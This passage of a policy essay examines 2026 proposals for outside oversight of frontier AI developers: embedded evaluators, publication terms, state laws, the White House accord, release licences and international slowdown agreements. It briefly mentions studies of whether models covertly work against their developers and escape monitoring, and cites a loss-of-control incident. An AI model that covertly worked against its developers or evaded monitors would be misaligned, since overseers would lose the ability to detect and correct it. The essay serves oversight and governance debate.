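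Nobody today could replace the invented 70% and 10% with measured rates. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results hold outside the test's specific settings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposal that has advanced furthest is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

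Evaluators who work inside the company have the clear advantage of being able to examine a model during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors act for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas a developer invites its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

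Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Six METR researchers have also had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

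OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
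- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

The evaluators can see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

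In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. His conclusion seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluator who is not allowed to publish can warn only the company. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, partly because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

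An earlier pilot shows how much the terms matter. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, Apollo negotiated better terms that allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least be able to learn what it could not check.

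Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if he is wrong about the reason for his dismissal, that fear could keep evaluators from hearing about a problem.

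None of these evaluators can delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings affect decisions little. Evaluators still have some indirect influence, because executives may not want to release a model that METR has publicly criticised, but this requires that evaluators can publish before the release.

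### State laws and the White House accord

Unlike a voluntary scheme, a law binds a company even if it wants to withdraw. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California and SB 315 in Illinois, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. A law requiring audits goes further, because the company can no longer choose whether anyone checks its claims. But an audit report cannot by itself halt an AI system or block its release, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient.

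Companies can also technically comply with such laws without changing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. An auditor could do little about vague statements in such a report, though it might catch false ones.

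A state can go further by suing. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is slow, but Bonta did not need OpenAI's consent to bring it, and a court will decide whether he is right.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than either state law. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It has no rules on how the reviews should work, so a company could comply by hiring a friendly consultant and keeping the report secret.

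The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing the November agreements. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise from 12 September, which suggests that a weak public standard can also give a company something easier to meet than its own promises.

### A licence to release

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model if tests showed an unacceptable risk. The tests would be compulsory for models above a certain computing threshold and would cover four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run them, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or private organisations could do so under government licence.

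Under the proposal, an independent party tests the model and the government decides. This would make an arbitrary ban harder, because officials would have to explain why they were ignoring a good test result. Amodei also wants the power confined to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. Rozenshtein draws a similar lesson from the export order that followed days later, arguing that Congress must supply meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch models on and off.

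Court review would be an obvious protection. The June order ended before any judge had ruled on it, so the law would need a short deadline. For example, an agency's ban could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The agency could then act alone in an emergency, but a lasting ban would need a second, independent decision. Judges would struggle with the technical evidence, and many would probably defer to the agency. They could still ask whether the agency had tested the model at all and whether it treated rival models the same way. In June, nobody made the Commerce Department show that it had done either.

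Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, suggested another form of licence in *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023). Developers would confidentially register each powerful model with a national agency, and nobody could legally sell, buy or give away an unregistered one. Companies that use AI would have to check the register, much as banks must check their customers. If the agency removed a model from the register, compliance departments at the companies using it would help enforce the decision. This would spread enforcement across thousands of companies, but one agency would still make the decision. The scheme would do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, except make it harder to earn money from later.

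In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) tries to cover internal use by proposing compulsory risk assessments before companies train or internally use a powerful model, and embedded evaluators required by law. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to help build its successors, so that people have time to study it. If capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress on safeguards, the law would allow further training or deployment to be blocked.

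InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. The company has also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. These steps slow Anthropic down, but nobody outside the company can enforce them.

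### The case against new federal powers

President Trump opposes strict rules because he thinks they could slow American progress and let China catch up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his response to the September proposal: "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone who would have to slow down. He has argued that developers should make AI safe by working in the open, and has criticised Amodei for implying that only a few companies can be trusted with it.

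The worry about start-ups has some basis. Laws such as SB 53 reserve their main duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden. A large customer, for instance, may demand the same paperwork from a small supplier. Still, a licence required only above a very high computing threshold would not affect most start-ups.

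Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the switch, so the regulator becomes the single point of failure. He overlooks the protections against favouritism in Amodei's June essay, but they are only a sentence long, and his objection is fair until somebody writes them into a bill.

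Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies instead. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race it proposed to slow down. A slower pace could protect its lead. Karpf sees this as a reason for public regulation, whereas Sacks uses much the same suspicion to argue against it.

The June export order weakens the administration's case because it showed that officials can already get a model taken offline. If the law stays as it is, they will keep that power with fewer safeguards than under any of the proposals.

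The table shows what each proposal would let somebody outside the developer do, and how far it had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | See | Publish | Delay | Forbid | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Much of the company's work | Within agreed limits | No | No | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| State transparency laws | What developers must disclose | Yes, for public disclosures | No | No | Passed in California and Illinois |
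| White House accord | Whatever the company shows its auditor | No rule | No | No | Signed, voluntary |
| Amodei's June licence | Compulsory test results | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No federal law |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | The new model, through evaluators | Not specified | Yes | Above set thresholds | No federal law; 14-day trial planned at Anthropic |
| Hadfield's register | Confidential details, for the agency | No | Yes | Yes, by striking a model off | No US law |

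Everything that has been carried out is on the side of seeing and publishing.

### Slowing down together

A developer that waits alone may fall behind, so several proposals involve joint action. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They wanted the world to prepare the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate halt because nobody has to give up anything yet.

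Amodei went further in September and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because a joint pause could break competition law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, wants countries to be able to stop development altogether. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian members of Parliament that by an off-switch he means the technical, institutional and legal capacity to restrict the development and spread of the most powerful systems, if governments ever want to. He accepts that the political will does not exist yet. The institute has drafted a model agreement, led by the United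 States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and have inspectors track AI chips.

Such an agreement would have to solve two problems, the first of which is verification. Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, and better algorithms may let a smaller, hidden cluster do the same work. Research leaves even fewer traces than training. Embedded evaluators could help, and Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. But it is difficult to imagine either the United States or China giving the other's evaluators unrestricted access to its best laboratories.

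The other problem is the incentive to cheat. Suppose a country gains *G* by secretly breaking the agreement, loses *P* if the others catch it, and faces a probability *q* of detection. It has a reason to comply only when:

*q* × *P* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty 5, inspectors must detect more than two-thirds of violations to deter it. If the gain is 100, because the winner expects a decisive advantage, they must detect more than 95%. A leader who believes that the winner of the race wins everything will therefore have reason to keep an agreement only if inspections are much better or penalties much harsher. The formula leaves out the danger to the cheater. A government that expected to lose control of its own secret model would expect to gain less from building one.

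Countries could respond to a violation with harsher penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies, imposing sanctions or, at the extreme, using force. The halting rules above also apply to these penalties, but with higher stakes. If any one member can declare a violation, a false alarm could start a serious conflict. Requiring all members to agree lets the accused country veto its own punishment. Excluding the accused from the vote avoids this, but in an agreement between two powers, its rival would then decide alone.

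Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first argument applies only to a pause by America alone, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits a year would use up about six months of that lead, but the real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models.

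Some politicians think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. An American ban would raise the same question about China, and someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful.

The Chinese reaction to the September plan was hostile. Amodei had proposed both cooperation on safety and tighter controls on chips for China, and the state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Combining the two is logical, since a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful, but it requires China to trust an agreement with a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

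The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than a slowdown. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If AI agents on Chinese servers attacked an American hospital, an official in Washington could use the hotline to ask Beijing to shut them down, and Beijing could make the same request of Washington if the roles were reversed. Each government would still decide whether to act on a request.
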